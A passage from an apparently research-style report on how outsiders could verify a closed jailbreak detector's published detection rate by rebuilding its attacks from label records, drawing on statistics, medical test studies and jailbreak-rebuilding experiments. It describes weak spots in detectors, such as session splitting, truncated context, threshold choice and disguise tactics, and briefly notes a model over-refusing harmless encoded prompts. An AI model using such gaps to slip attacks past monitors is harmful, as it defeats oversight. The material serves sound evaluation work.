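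Session splitting is a problem for any record that describes one conversation. Suppose an attacker divides a request among three conversations and the detector flags one. The company could report that it caught one attack out of one, or one conversation out of three. The record therefore has to show which conversations belong together, and the company has to say whether it is counting attacks or conversations.

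The result also depends on how much of the interaction the detector can inspect. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues distinguish monitors that inspect a single turn, a whole session, or several linked sessions. When an attack is spread across sessions, a detector that reads one session at a time can judge only the parts, and some of these may be requests it should allow. MLCommons avoids the problem by excluding multi-turn attacks. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues say they were excluded because conversational state and adaptive attackers make individual attacks harder to label.

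### Agreement between annotators

Labels are useful only if the outsider understands them as the company did. The usual test is to have two people label the same items independently. Raw agreement can be misleading when one label is very common, as it was with Bin Safi's graders. A statistic called kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

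How well annotators agree depends heavily on what they compare. Suppose two people read attack 17, which has six messages, and both find a harmless opening, a narrowing and a request. One thinks the narrowing starts at the fourth message and the other at the fifth, but both think the request is the sixth. Each has marked two of the five gaps between messages as phase boundaries, and they agree on three of the five gaps, or 60%. By chance they would agree on 52% ($0.4 \times 0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.6$), so kappa for the boundaries is only 0.17, although they gave the attack the same phase count and sequence label.

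This disagreement would hardly matter to an outsider, who would write four harmless messages instead of three. It would matter more if one annotator recorded only two phases, a harmless opening and a request, with no separate narrowing, because the outsider would then write a much more abrupt attack. A company that publishes phase counts should therefore report how often its annotators agreed on the whole sequence, which is more important than a kappa for the exact boundaries.

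Iyer and colleagues provide the most useful agreement figures for tactics. Besides the 507 leaves, they use a grid of 24 cells that combine four attacker goals with six kinds of technique. Two people labelled 115 attacks and chose the same cell for 99 of them (86.1%). For the leaves, kappa was 0.70. Chance agreement is presumably small with hundreds of leaves to choose from, so the annotators probably chose different leaves for somewhat under 30% of the attacks, about twice the rate of disagreement for cells.

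The goal of an attack seems easier to identify than the technique. When Iyer and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 reclassify 200 attacks, it chose the same goal as their original pipeline for 94.5% of them but the same cell for only 80.5%. All these figures are for attacks taken from research papers, whose authors usually explain what they are doing, so agreement on raw conversations could well be lower.

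If an outsider interprets 14% of the labels differently from the company and gets everything else right, the detection rate can be off by at most 14 percentage points. The error would usually be much smaller, because it reaches 14 points only if the detector catches every attack of one kind and none of the other.

Giarrusso and colleagues do not report how often their human annotators agreed with each other, but they compared the human labels with those of GPT-5, a model from 2025. They gave it 91 dialogues with successful attacks, without the chatbot's last reply, and asked which techniques were likely to make the chatbot comply. With the taxonomy in its instructions, GPT-5 found on average 26% of the families and 20% of the second-level techniques that the humans had marked. Newer models may do considerably better, and predicting which techniques will succeed is harder than identifying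 the ones in a dialogue. Still, it is unwise to assume that a model given the taxonomy will apply it as the original annotators did.

The benchmark paper by Maple, Yucel and colleagues also contains agreement figures, but for judgments of the chatbot's responses. Nine reviewers assessed 40 responses, and their reliability was 0.88 on whether a response was unsafe, 0.54 on whether it treated the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and 0.63 on how much practical help it gave. This favours a label record that states whether the attack worked over one that rates the response in detail.

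### Coarse and fine labels

With Scale AI's seven tactics, the 537 attacks average 77 per tactic. With a 507-leaf taxonomy, they would average about one per leaf. Combining a few coarse fields also makes the groups small. Seven tactics, three sequences and four possible phase counts make 84 cells with about six attacks each, so a single verdict changes a cell's detection rate by about 17 percentage points. Real attacks are spread unevenly, so many cells would be empty. In the Rome dataset, the most successful pair of techniques occurred in only 20 of the 1,364 dialogues.

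Coarse labels put more attacks in each cell, but the attacks may have little in common. The first MLCommons benchmark to use the taxonomy has twelve attacks for eight categories, so each category's result comes from only one or two methods. An outsider who knew only the category could choose a different method and still match the label. Even 507 leaves are too coarse in places. Iyer and colleagues found 60 leaves that each contained ten or more distinct techniques, and the largest, for manipulated images, had 126.

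Naming the attack method would be more precise if researchers used names consistently, but Iyer and colleagues found 29 names for GCG, a well-known automated attack, in 376 papers. A label record should refer to a particular definition, preferably in a dated version of the taxonomy. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues want new kinds of attack to be added as new leaves in the taxonomy without relabeling old attacks, which would keep records from different years comparable.

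Attackers can also learn more from fine labels, especially if the company publishes results for each label. MLCommons reports how often attacks in each category produced unsafe responses, averaged over the tested models. The rate was 35.7% for role play and templates and 32.8% for wrappers and schemas, which put the request into a structured format. The rates for direct overrides, encoding tricks and small changes to the text were all between 12.0% and 14.9%. Attackers could have learned much of this from published papers, so the averages probably help them little.

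MLCommons withholds the attacks in each category, each model's results by category, and the list of which attack it applied to which base request. Maple, Yucel and colleagues cite concerns about misuse and developers training on the test. Labels that gave each attack's base request number and specific tactic would reveal much of that list. A company that followed MLCommons' reasoning would therefore publish only coarse labels, and perhaps show the finer ones to auditors.

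### Turn counts and the onset of harm

Numbers that a program can count are in some ways the best fields. Annotators can't disagree about them once someone has defined a turn, and they reveal little about how an attack works. For example, the benchmark that Hu and colleagues published in June 2026 has 14,038 conversations, of which 5,856 are attacks and the rest harmless. The conversations run from 2 to 102 turns, with a mean of 9.3 and a median of 8.

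The benchmark also distinguishes attacks by how the harm begins. In gradual escalation, the attacker steers a harmless conversation towards the goal. This takes 9 to 32 turns in the artificial examples that Hu and colleagues added. In sudden insertion, the harmful request arrives without a transition. One 20-turn attack can therefore contain many suspicious messages and another only one. A record could show this by giving the position of the first harmful message, though someone would have to judge which message that was.

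Length matters because a detector may not process the whole attack. The detector that Hu and colleagues built keeps only the 24 most recent turns and cuts each turn off after 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). In a 60-turn attack, it drops the first 36 turns, which may include the whole harmless opening. In a long message, the harmful part may come after the cutoff. A closed detector could have similar limits that outsiders don't know about. An outsider who matched the sequence and the phase count but wrote shorter messages might then give the detector text that was cut off in the company's test.

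Averages are a poor substitute for the length of each attack. Hu and colleagues note that one of their sources, a set of short manipulative conversations called Red Queen, consists entirely of five-turn attacks, while another relies mostly on adopted personas. Tactic and length are therefore correlated in the benchmark. Someone who knew only how many attacks used each tactic and how many had each length could match both sets of totals and still pair tactics with the wrong lengths, an error that one record per attack would prevent.

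### Severity ratings

A company could also record how dangerous each attack is. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, published a draft rating framework for cyberattacks in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes its four components, each scored from 0 to 3: how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone can use it, and how easily someone can find it. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework in the meantime.

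The severity rating changes as other tools improve. Anthropic illustrated this for a similar scale, which it proposed in July 2026, with a hypothetical jailbreak that makes a model find the software vulnerability Log4Shell. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find Log4Shell. It would get the lowest rating today, even though the model does the same thing, because every scanner now detects the vulnerability. A severity rating in a label record is therefore of little use without its date.

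A danger rating would not help an outsider write the attack, because two equally dangerous attacks may have no wording, tactic or sequence in common. But it would help a buyer interpret the detection rate. If a detector catches 90% of attacks, the buyer will want to know whether the missed 10% are mostly trivial or include the most dangerous ones.

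## When two attack corpora count as equivalent

An outsider can learn from label records which kinds of attack to write, but two test sets with the same kinds of attack can still give different detection rates. An attack corpus includes both the attacks and the harmless items for comparison. A new corpus is equivalent to the original if the same detector has the same expected detection rate and expected false-positive rate on both. The definition uses expected rates to allow for chance, since two samples of 100 attacks from the same source will rarely give exactly the same detection rate.

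### The equivalence condition

Sort the attacks into cells, so that all the attacks in a cell have the same labels. If $w_c$ is the share of attacks in cell $c$, and $d_c$ is the share of that cell's attacks that the detector flags, the overall detection rate is

$$D = \sum_c w_c\, d_c .$$

Two corpora therefore have the same expected detection rate if their shares match and the detection rate within each cell does not depend on who wrote the attacks. If the shares don't match, the outsider can reweight the results to correct for the difference. The second condition can be called label sufficiency, because the labels must be sufficient to predict how often the detector will flag an attack.

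The share of each kind of attack matters because a detector can catch far more attacks of one kind than of another, as the simple detector in AgentDrift did. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six filters against ten published attack methods. Among attacks aimed at GPT-4o, the research detector GradSafe flagged 97% of those that escalated gradually over a conversation and none of those that presented the request as a programming task.

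Equivalence also depends on the detector. Another filter in the same study, Meta's PromptGuard, flagged every attack of both kinds, so any mixture of them would give a 100% detection rate. An outsider who has shown that a corpus is equivalent for one company's detector has to show it again for another company's.

### A worked example

Suppose a company tests its detector on attacks that use three tactics. An outsider writes new attacks with the same tactics but finds attacks with the third tactic easiest to write, so the new corpus has a different mix of tactics. For each tactic, the detector catches the same share of attacks in both corpora.

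| Tactic | Company's share | Outsider's share | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 20% | 98% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 95% |
| C | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| Overall detection rate | 91.5% | 83.1% | |

The company's overall rate is $0.5 \times 98 + 0.3 \times 95 + 0.2 \times 70 = 91.5\%$, and the outsider's is 83.1%. The whole 8.4-point gap comes from the mixture of tactics. To remove it, the outsider weights the three detection rates by the company's shares, which gives 91.5%. The outsider needs only those shares, which anyone can count from the label records, and not the company's detection rate for each tactic.

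Epidemiologists call this direct standardisation and have used it since the nineteenth century to compare death rates. *Direct Standardization (Age-Adjusted Death Rates)*, a 1995 guide by Curtin and Klein for the US National Center for Health Statistics, gives an invented example of two communities with 50 and 40 deaths per 1,000 people. The community with 40 deaths has the higher death rate at every age, but only 10% of its people are 65 or over, compared with 60% in the other. With the same age distribution applied to both, the rates become 42 and 52. In the same way, a detector could do worse on every tactic and still have the better overall rate.

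Now suppose the detector catches only 50% of the outsider's tactic C attacks, while still catching 70% of the company's. The outsider's overall rate falls to 73.1%. Reweighting by the company's own shares raises it to 87.5%, still four points below the company's figure. Other weights would give 91.5%, but using them would not be legitimate because they would describe a mixture that the company never tested.

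The disagreement over tactic C comes to only four points because a fifth of the company's attacks use it; the detection rates for the tactic itself differ by 20 points. With the outsider's mixture, in which half the attacks use tactic C, the same disagreement changes the overall detection rate by ten points (83.1% against 73.1%). One could therefore attribute 14.4 points of the original 18.4-point gap to the mixture and 4 to tactic C, or 8.4 to the mixture and 10 to tactic C.

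Both ways of splitting the gap are arithmetically correct. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025), on prediction models that get worse over time, changes the mixture first and measures the remaining difference on the new mixture, which corresponds to 8.4 and 10. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) compares old and new performance on a shared third distribution. The company's own mixture is the natural choice for checking a published detection rate, since the published rate is for that mixture. The outsider should also report the rate for each tactic. Curtin and Klein warn that standardisation is no substitute for examining the separate groups, and the 20-point difference is the most useful number here.

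Overall rates can also completely hide differences in the rates for individual tactics. If the detector caught 93% of the outsider's tactic A attacks, 95% of tactic B and 82.5% of tactic C, the reweighted rate would be exactly 91.5%, and the corpora would pass as equivalent on the overall rate even though the rates for two of the three tactics differ.

Reweighting also fails if the outsider has no attacks in one of the company's cells. *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh, 2023) deals with the medical version of this problem, in which researchers want to know how well a prediction model would do in a population where they know the patients' characteristics but not their outcomes. The outsider similarly knows the labels of the company's attacks but not the verdicts.

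One of their requirements, positivity, is that every kind of case in that population also occurs in the data with known outcomes. An outsider without any tactic C attacks would know that tactics A and B contribute 77.5 points to the company's rate, but tactic C could add anything from 0 to 20 points, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 77.5% to 97.5%. Extra tactics that the company never used don't affect the estimate, because they get a weight of zero.

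### Why labels cannot guarantee sufficiency

A detector has no information about who wrote an attack, but it can still catch 70% of one person's tactic C attacks and 50% of another's. Suppose tactic C is an appeal to authority. Half of the company's attacks are clumsy and half are subtle, and the detector catches 90% of the clumsy ones and 50% of the subtle ones, or 70% in all. If the outsider writes only subtle attacks, the detector catches 50%. Both have labelled their attacks correctly, but the label doesn't record subtlety, which affects detection. If the corpora had a field for subtlety and the outsider had written some clumsy attacks too, reweighting would have removed the gap.

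*Decision-analytical models as causal models* (2026) gives a general rule for carrying results from one population to another. There must be no unmeasured characteristic that both influences the outcome and differs in distribution between the populations. An omitted feature is harmless if it doesn't affect detection or if its distribution is the same in both corpora. The attack author's choice of text editor probably differs between the corpora but has no effect on detection. Language may have a large effect, but it can be left out if everyone wrote in English. Message length and strength of disguise, which the record for attack 17 omitted, could easily affect detection and also differ between authors.

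Even if the company adds fields for such features, it can't be sure that it has found them all. If the detector is a neural network, its developers probably don't have a complete list of what affects its output, and outsiders know less. Labels sufficient for every possible detector would have to specify the attack's exact wording, since any change in wording could alter some detector's output. Those labels would reveal the payload, so a company that withholds payloads can make it more plausible that its labels are sufficient, but it can't be certain.

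Steingrimsson and colleagues call the corresponding assumption conditional transportability and describe it as untestable, because nobody has observed the outcomes in the population of interest. The outsider is slightly better off, because the company has published its overall detection rate. If the reweighted rate differs from the published rate by more than sampling error can explain, something other than the mixture must differ. The cause could be insufficient labels or a change in the detector. A match is weaker evidence, since differences between cells may have cancelled out. The company could make the comparison much more demanding by publishing a detection rate for each cell.

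The outsider can also calculate how much the result depends on the assumption. Steingrimsson and colleagues suppose that it fails by a fixed amount and see how far the answer moves. For a yes-or-no outcome, their method multiplies the odds by a constant $k$. If the detector catches a share $d$ of the outsider's attacks in some cell, it would catch

$$d' = \frac{k\,d}{k\,d + 1 - d}$$

of the company's attacks with the same labels. Label sufficiency corresponds to $k = 1$. In the example with rates of 98%, 95% and 50%, a $k$ of 2 moves the reweighted rate from 87.5% to 92.1%, and a $k$ of one half moves it to 81.8%. An outsider who thinks that the labels could leave room for a twofold difference in the odds should therefore report a range of about 82% to 92%, which includes the company's 91.5%.

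Choosing $k$ takes judgment, and a factor of two may be too small. In *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026), one detector caught 74% of the persuasion attacks written by GPT-3.5 but only 24% of those written by Llama 2, a nearly ninefold difference in the odds, although the samples were small. Steingrimsson and colleagues suggest using the overall outcome rate in the population to choose a plausible range. That would be circular here, because the company's overall rate is the claim the outsider is checking.

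### Spectrum effects in medical tests

Medical researchers have long studied the same difficulty. A test's sensitivity is the share of ill people it detects, and its specificity is the share of healthy people it correctly clears. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that both can change with the group of patients, an observation they trace to a 1978 paper by Ransohoff and Feinstein. Most diseases are a matter of degree and every measurement has some error, so a test mostly misclassifies people close to the cut-off. The test will therefore look worse in a group with many borderline cases than in one where everyone is clearly ill or clearly well.

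A hypothetical test for bacterial infection has a sensitivity and specificity of 97% in a study of 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 patients from an orthopaedic clinic. In the general population, its sensitivity is 72% and its specificity is 92%. If one patient in ten has an infection, the clinic figures imply that 78% of positive results are correct, but the population figures imply that only 50% are.

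Attacks can also cluster near a detector's threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues tested a detector on a family of 500 attacks that all disguised the same request. The detector caught 11.4% of the attacks at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, and all 500 at a slightly lower threshold that wrongly flagged 7.6%. Most of the attacks must therefore have scored just under the higher threshold. An outsider who reproduced the test at that threshold with slightly more blatant versions could have measured a detection rate near 100% instead of 11.4%.

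*Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* (Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues, 2009) reports a real case that closely resembles a failure of label sufficiency. The same pathologists used a microscope to look for the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in stomach samples from Portugal and Mozambique, which were collected under the same protocol. A DNA test served as the standard for who was infected. The pathologists found the bacterium in 100 of 104 infected Portuguese patients (96.2%) but in only 63 of 95 infected Mozambicans (66.3%). All of these patients had the label "infected", just as every attack in a cell might have the label "appeal to authority".

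The Mozambicans probably had milder infections. Among the patients who tested positive by both methods, 20.6% of the Mozambicans and 5.0% of the Portuguese had a low density of bacteria. The explanation isn't certain, since the Portuguese were mostly male shipyard workers and the Mozambicans were hospital outpatients, most of them women.

Reweighting by density would not resolve this either, because the density scores came from the same microscope examination that missed a third of the Mozambican infections, so those infections have no score. Similarly, testers of detectors should not rate an attack's subtlety by whether the detector caught it. The rating must come from someone who has not seen the detector's result.

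Companies' own tests may contain too many easy cases. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, a 2026 review of software that reads chest X-rays, warns that vendors' test sets may have more images with obvious disease, which inflates the reported performance. A company could do the same with jailbreaks, without being dishonest, by testing on the kinds of attack it built the filter to stop. But a company with skilled red teamers may also have harder attacks than most outsiders can write, so an outsider should not assume that the company's test is the easier one.

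The company's 91.5% is correct for its own unusual mixture of attacks, and misleads only people who apply it to a different one. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that some researchers prefer the term "spectrum effect" to the older "spectrum bias" for a similar reason, because an estimate from a narrow group of patients is valid for that group. Usher-Smith and colleagues point to a reporting guideline under which researchers should describe how severe the disease was among their patients. The equivalent for a detector would be a published breakdown of the attacks by strength of disguise.

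### Rates that measure different quantities

Matching the shares is useful only if the company and the outsider are measuring the same thing. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine this problem for attack success rates, which are supposed to measure how often attacks get a harmful response from a model. They treat a reported rate as an estimate of a probability defined by the criteria for success, the distribution of the attackers' goals, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attackers' resources and knowledge.

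Comparing two rates requires conceptual coherence, meaning that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing, and measurement validity, meaning that each reported rate accurately measures its own probability.

Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a 2023 study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack method and 31% for an older one. For each harmful request, the study collected 392 responses with its own method and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, but it collected only one response with the older method. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the two rates measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to judging a new treatment by survival after two years and the standard treatment by survival after three. They also showed that repetition alone can produce a high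 success rate. When they sent undisguised requests to an older model, Llama 2, 50 times each at a very high randomness setting, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once.

Detection rates depend on similar choices.

| Part of the definition | Attack success rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Success criteria | Which responses count as harmful | Which items count as attacks, and which outputs count as a flag |
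| Goals | The distribution of harmful requests | The shares of base requests and harm topics |
| Conditions | What attackers know and how many attempts they get | The same, including whether they saw verdicts while revising their attacks |
| Aggregation | How several responses become one result per request | How several turns or variants become one verdict per attack |

Suppose a company has ten variants of each base request, and its detector independently has a 90% chance of flagging each one. The detection rate per variant is 90%. If the company counts a request as caught when the detector flags any of its variants, the rate is almost exactly 100%. If the detector has to flag all ten, the rate is 35%. Real variants resemble each other, so the three rates would be closer together, but an outsider who used a different counting rule from the company's could still get a very different rate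 with a perfectly matched corpus. Chouldechova and colleagues note that researchers often can't correct such mismatches afterwards unless someone has logged the results in great detail. In this case, a log of the verdict for each variant would be enough.

Detection rates should be easier to measure validly, because a detector's verdict, when visible, needs no judge to interpret it. They become harder to measure when outsiders can't tell the detector's refusals from the model's own. A detector that flags half of the attacks will then seem to flag 80% if the model refuses 60% of the rest.

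Even a judge that is equally accurate on every system can distort a comparison of their attack success rates. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge's errors are mostly missed successes on the first system and mostly false alarms on the second.

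The company and the outsider also have to agree on what deserves a flag. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten requests that an earlier study had listed as violations of OpenAI's rules on political activities. They judged that answering one would clearly break the rules, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A detector that applied the rules perfectly would therefore flag between one and eight of the ten, and a tester who treated all ten as attacks would count the rest as misses.

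### Matching the harmless items

The false-positive rate follows the same formula as the detection rate, with cells of harmless items in place of cells of attacks, so it is just as sensitive to the mixture. Xin and colleagues combined five existing benchmarks and removed requests that were too similar, which left 417 harmful requests in ten categories. They paired each with a harmless request on the same topic, as JailbreakBench does, and ran the filters on both sets without applying any jailbreaks.

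| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation API | 77% | 5% |
| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| o3 (a general-purpose model) | 99% | 14% |

PromptGuard flagged everything, so it would look like the best of the six without the harmless half, and an outsider could reproduce its detection rate with any attacks. Matching detection rates are evidence that two corpora are equivalent only if the detector distinguishes attacks from harmless text.

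The false-positive rates in the table would probably be lower if the mixture included ordinary requests. For example, o3 wrongly flagged 14% of harmless requests on dangerous topics. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary ones (an invented figure), its overall false-positive rate would be 7.5% if half of the harmless requests were on dangerous topics, and 2.3% if a tenth were.

Harmless requests should match the attacks in form as well as in topic. Xin and colleagues' harmless requests are in plain language, while the jailbreaks in their main experiment are disguised. InjecGuard flagged fewer than half of the plain harmful requests but all of the requests disguised as programming tasks for GPT-4o. It was probably reacting to the disguise. If so, it would also flag harmless requests in the same disguise, but the corpus has none.

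*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of how models respond to encoded prompts, shows why harmless prompts are necessary. Llama-3.1-8B refused 99% of the harmful encoded prompts, which could mean either that it recognised the harm or that it refused anything encoded. Only harmless prompts in the same encoding can separate the two explanations, and evaluators also need to compare the refusal rate for those prompts with the rate for the same prompts in plain text. A 99% refusal rate for encoded harmless prompts would be a serious problem if the model refused 10% of the plain versions, but unremarkable if it refused 95% of them.

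Testers can also distort the false-positive rate by using the detector to choose the harmless items. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports a filter that blocked between 76% and 81% of harmless texts chosen to be difficult, and contrasts this with a study of image prompts that found false-positive rates of 0.0% to 0.4%. In the image study, the filter under test had already passed the images as safe, and the researchers rewrote any prompt that set off a false alarm. The two results involve different material, so the size of the gap between them means little. But an outsider who wrote new harmless items would probably fail to replicate the near-zero rate, even with the right topics and forms. The company should therefore say how it selected its harmless items and whether it used the detector to do so.

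Harmless items can affect the detection rate, because developers often use them to set the threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues set one detector's threshold so that it would flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions. The same threshold wrongly flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of prompts from real users, depending on which of four language models the detector was monitoring. When they set the threshold on real prompts, the false-positive rate came close to 5%, but the detector caught fewer attacks. For Llama 2, the average detection rate over twelve families of attack fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. Two companies could therefore use the same detector and the same attacks, both report a false-positive rate of about 5%, and publish detection rates almost 40 percentage points apart.

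An outsider who queries a closed detector can't move its threshold, so a poor choice of harmless items will distort only the false-positive rate. In most cases the company could avoid this by publishing its harmless items in full, since something like a question about the history of bombs is of little use to an attacker. The outsider could then rerun that half of the test with the same items instead of replicating it with new ones. Developers might train on the published items, but the company could keep some back for its own later tests.

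## How closely a rebuilt corpus matches the original

Nobody seems to have published an attempt to rebuild a closed detector's test attacks from label records. Researchers have rebuilt other test sets from much fuller descriptions, but scores on the rebuilt sets often differed from scores on the originals by several percentage points or more.

### The ImageNet rebuild

The classic case involves ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for almost a decade to compare programs that recognise objects. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set of 10,000 images by the original method. They took photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, at about the same time as the originals, and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. A wide range of programs were 11 to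 14 percentage points less accurate on the new images. Sampling error was about one point, so chance could not explain the drop.

Later programs lost slightly less accuracy on the new images than earlier ones, and the ranking of the programs hardly changed. One of the best fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older program, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. If the drop had come from years of tuning to the old test images, the later programs should have lost the most, because their developers had the most opportunity to tune them. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest of their candidate images, they got the original accuracies back almost exactly.

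An outsider who measures a detection rate of 80% when the company published 91% faces the same puzzle, but with results from only one detector. The company could help by running an open filter, such as Llama Guard, on its secret attacks and publishing that rate. The outsider could then run the same version of the filter on the new attacks. A clear difference between the filter's two rates would show that the corpora differ, regardless of how the closed detector performs. Matching rates would be weaker evidence that the corpora are alike, because filters differ in what they miss.

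### How noisy labels bias the match

Recht and colleagues had tried to make the new images as easy as the old ones. They measured each image's selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed with its label, and chose new images with the same spread of frequencies as the old ones. For example, if 40% of the old goldfish pictures had frequencies between 60% and 80%, four of the ten new goldfish pictures came from that range. The new test set was slightly easier by this measure, with an average frequency of 73% against 71% for the old one.

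Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the lost accuracy to this matching. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so the measured frequencies were noisy. The noise led to a bias as follows:

1. ImageNet's makers had kept only images with high selection frequencies, while the new candidates, straight from Flickr, included many poor ones.
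2. Suppose eight out of ten workers select a candidate. Poor images are common among the candidates, so this one is more likely to be a worse image that got lucky than a better one that was unlucky.
3. Suppose eight out of ten workers select an ImageNet image. Good images are common there, so its true frequency is probably higher than 80%.
4. Matching the two images by their measured frequencies therefore tends to replace a better image with a worse one, even though the measurement errors average out to zero for any given image.

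Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching two piles of coins, one of coins that always land heads and the other of fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and picks out the fair coins that landed heads each time, about one in a thousand. These coins now have the same records as the rigged ones, so only flipping the coins again will reveal the difference.

In a simple mathematical model of the problem, with $n$ workers per image, the true selection frequencies in the rebuilt test set follow the mixture

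$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\; p_{\text{original}} \;+\; \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\; p_{\text{candidates}},$$

where the two $p$'s are the distributions of true frequencies in the original test set and among the candidates, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the shape of the candidates' distribution. If both are 2, ten workers per image leave 29% of the rebuilt set looking like unfiltered candidates. Forty workers leave 9%.

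Engstrom and colleagues then measured the selection frequencies again by showing each image to 40 new workers. The average was 85.2% for the ImageNet images and 80.7% for the rebuilt set, so the rebuilt set was harder. Both averages rose, probably because they screened the workers more carefully. The bias accounted for about 8.1 points, or 69%, of the original $11.7 \pm 1.0$ point drop, leaving $3.6 \pm 1.5$ points unexplained. That remainder is small but clearly above zero, even though the rebuild followed an unusually well-documented recipe.

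The same bias can affect attacks. Suppose that annotators label each attack as clumsy or subtle, and that they are right 80% of the time. Skilled red teamers wrote the company's attacks, 80% of which really are subtle. The outsider gets a language model to draft a large number of attacks, of which only 20% are subtle, and fills the company's "subtle" cell with drafts that the annotators labelled subtle. Out of every 100 drafts, they give that label to 16 of the 20 subtle ones and, by mistake, to 16 of the 80 clumsy ones. Half of the outsider's "subtle" attacks are therefore clumsy. If the detector catches 90% of clumsy attacks and 50% of subtle ones, the results are:

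| | Company | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Truly subtle, among all attacks or drafts | 80% | 20% |
| Truly subtle, among those labelled subtle | 94% | 50% |
| Detection rate for the "subtle" cell | 52% | 70% |

The detector looks 18 points better in the outsider's test, although both sides used equally good annotators. The bias makes this test easier because clumsy attacks are easier to catch, whereas it made the new ImageNet test harder because poor photographs are harder to recognise.

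A second round of labelling by new annotators would expose the problem. They would again label 76% of the attacks in the company's cell as subtle, but only 50% of those in the outsider's cell. The company would have to get its own attacks relabelled and publish the result. Fields that a program can count exactly, such as the number of messages, don't have this bias, which is another reason to include them in label records.

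### Thirty rebuilt jailbreaks

The best evidence on rebuilding jailbreaks comes from *Jailbreak Foundry*, which used AI agents to rebuild 30 published attacks. One agent turned each paper into a plan, another wrote the code, and a third checked the code against the plan line by line. According to the project's presentation at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, 22 of the attacks had official code that the agents could consult, and the other eight had only a paper. *Jailbreak Foundry* then ran each rebuilt attack under the conditions in the attack's original paper, as far as possible, and compared its success rate with the published one.

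The rebuilt attacks' success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the originals'. This average is small because large errors in opposite directions, from 16 points too low to 20 points too high, mostly cancel out. Twelve of the 30 attacks were off by more than five points, and six by more than ten. The developers report an average error of 5.7 points, ignoring direction, but three of the differences they list don't match the success rates beside them. Correcting those raises the average to 5.9.

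The procedure also favoured high success rates. If a rebuilt attack fell more than ten points short of the published rate, a more powerful agent tried to repair it, and the developers kept the new version if it did at least as well. They did nothing similar for attacks that exceeded the published rate. Six attacks went through this repair step, which cut their average shortfall from 16.2 to 7.6 points. Without it, the average difference from the published rates across all attacks would have been between one and two points below zero.

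The published rates also allow a comparison of the attacks with and without official code:

| Material available | Attacks | Average difference from the published success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Paper and official code | 22 | +2.0 points |
| Paper only | 8 | −4.5 points |
| All | 30 | +0.3 points |

These are different attacks, so the comparison isn't clean. *Jailbreak Foundry* includes a better test, which rebuilt the same five attacks from the papers alone and then with the code as well. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. The code added only about five points for two attacks but 48.6 points for another. According to the developers, it mostly supplied small details that the papers had left out, such as default settings and what to do after a failed attempt. They chose these five partly because they included some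 of the largest errors, so the typical effect of missing code is probably smaller.

A label record contains far less information than any of these papers. A jailbreak paper explains its method over many pages and often prints its prompt templates, which the planning agent copied word for word. The record for attack 17, described earlier, has eight short entries. Agents with a whole paper can miss the original success rate by ten points, so an outsider with eight entries should expect individual attacks to differ from the originals by more than that in some respects, and can only hope the differences average out over the corpus.

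The error in detection rates could still be smaller or larger than the error in attack success rates. If a rebuilt attack fails because the outsider left out a detail, a detector may be just as likely to flag it as the original. But a change of wording that makes no difference to the target model could be enough to get an attack past a detector.

The agents also knew the published success rate and tried again when their result fell far short of it. This is reasonable for someone who wants working copies of known attacks. But an outsider who kept revising attacks until the detector's rate matched the company's would get a match whether or not the company's figure was right, so the outsider should finish the corpus before sending any of it to the detector.

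A matching success rate doesn't prove that a rebuilt attack is a faithful copy. The developers checked faithfulness separately for a few attacks. All 50 prompts from one rebuilt attack had the intended structure. They also scored four attacks on eight criteria, including the main steps, the control flow and the prompts, and the totals ranged from 12 to 16 out of 16. An outsider can't do the same for an attack rebuilt from a label record, since there is no original to compare it with.

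### The same label with different results

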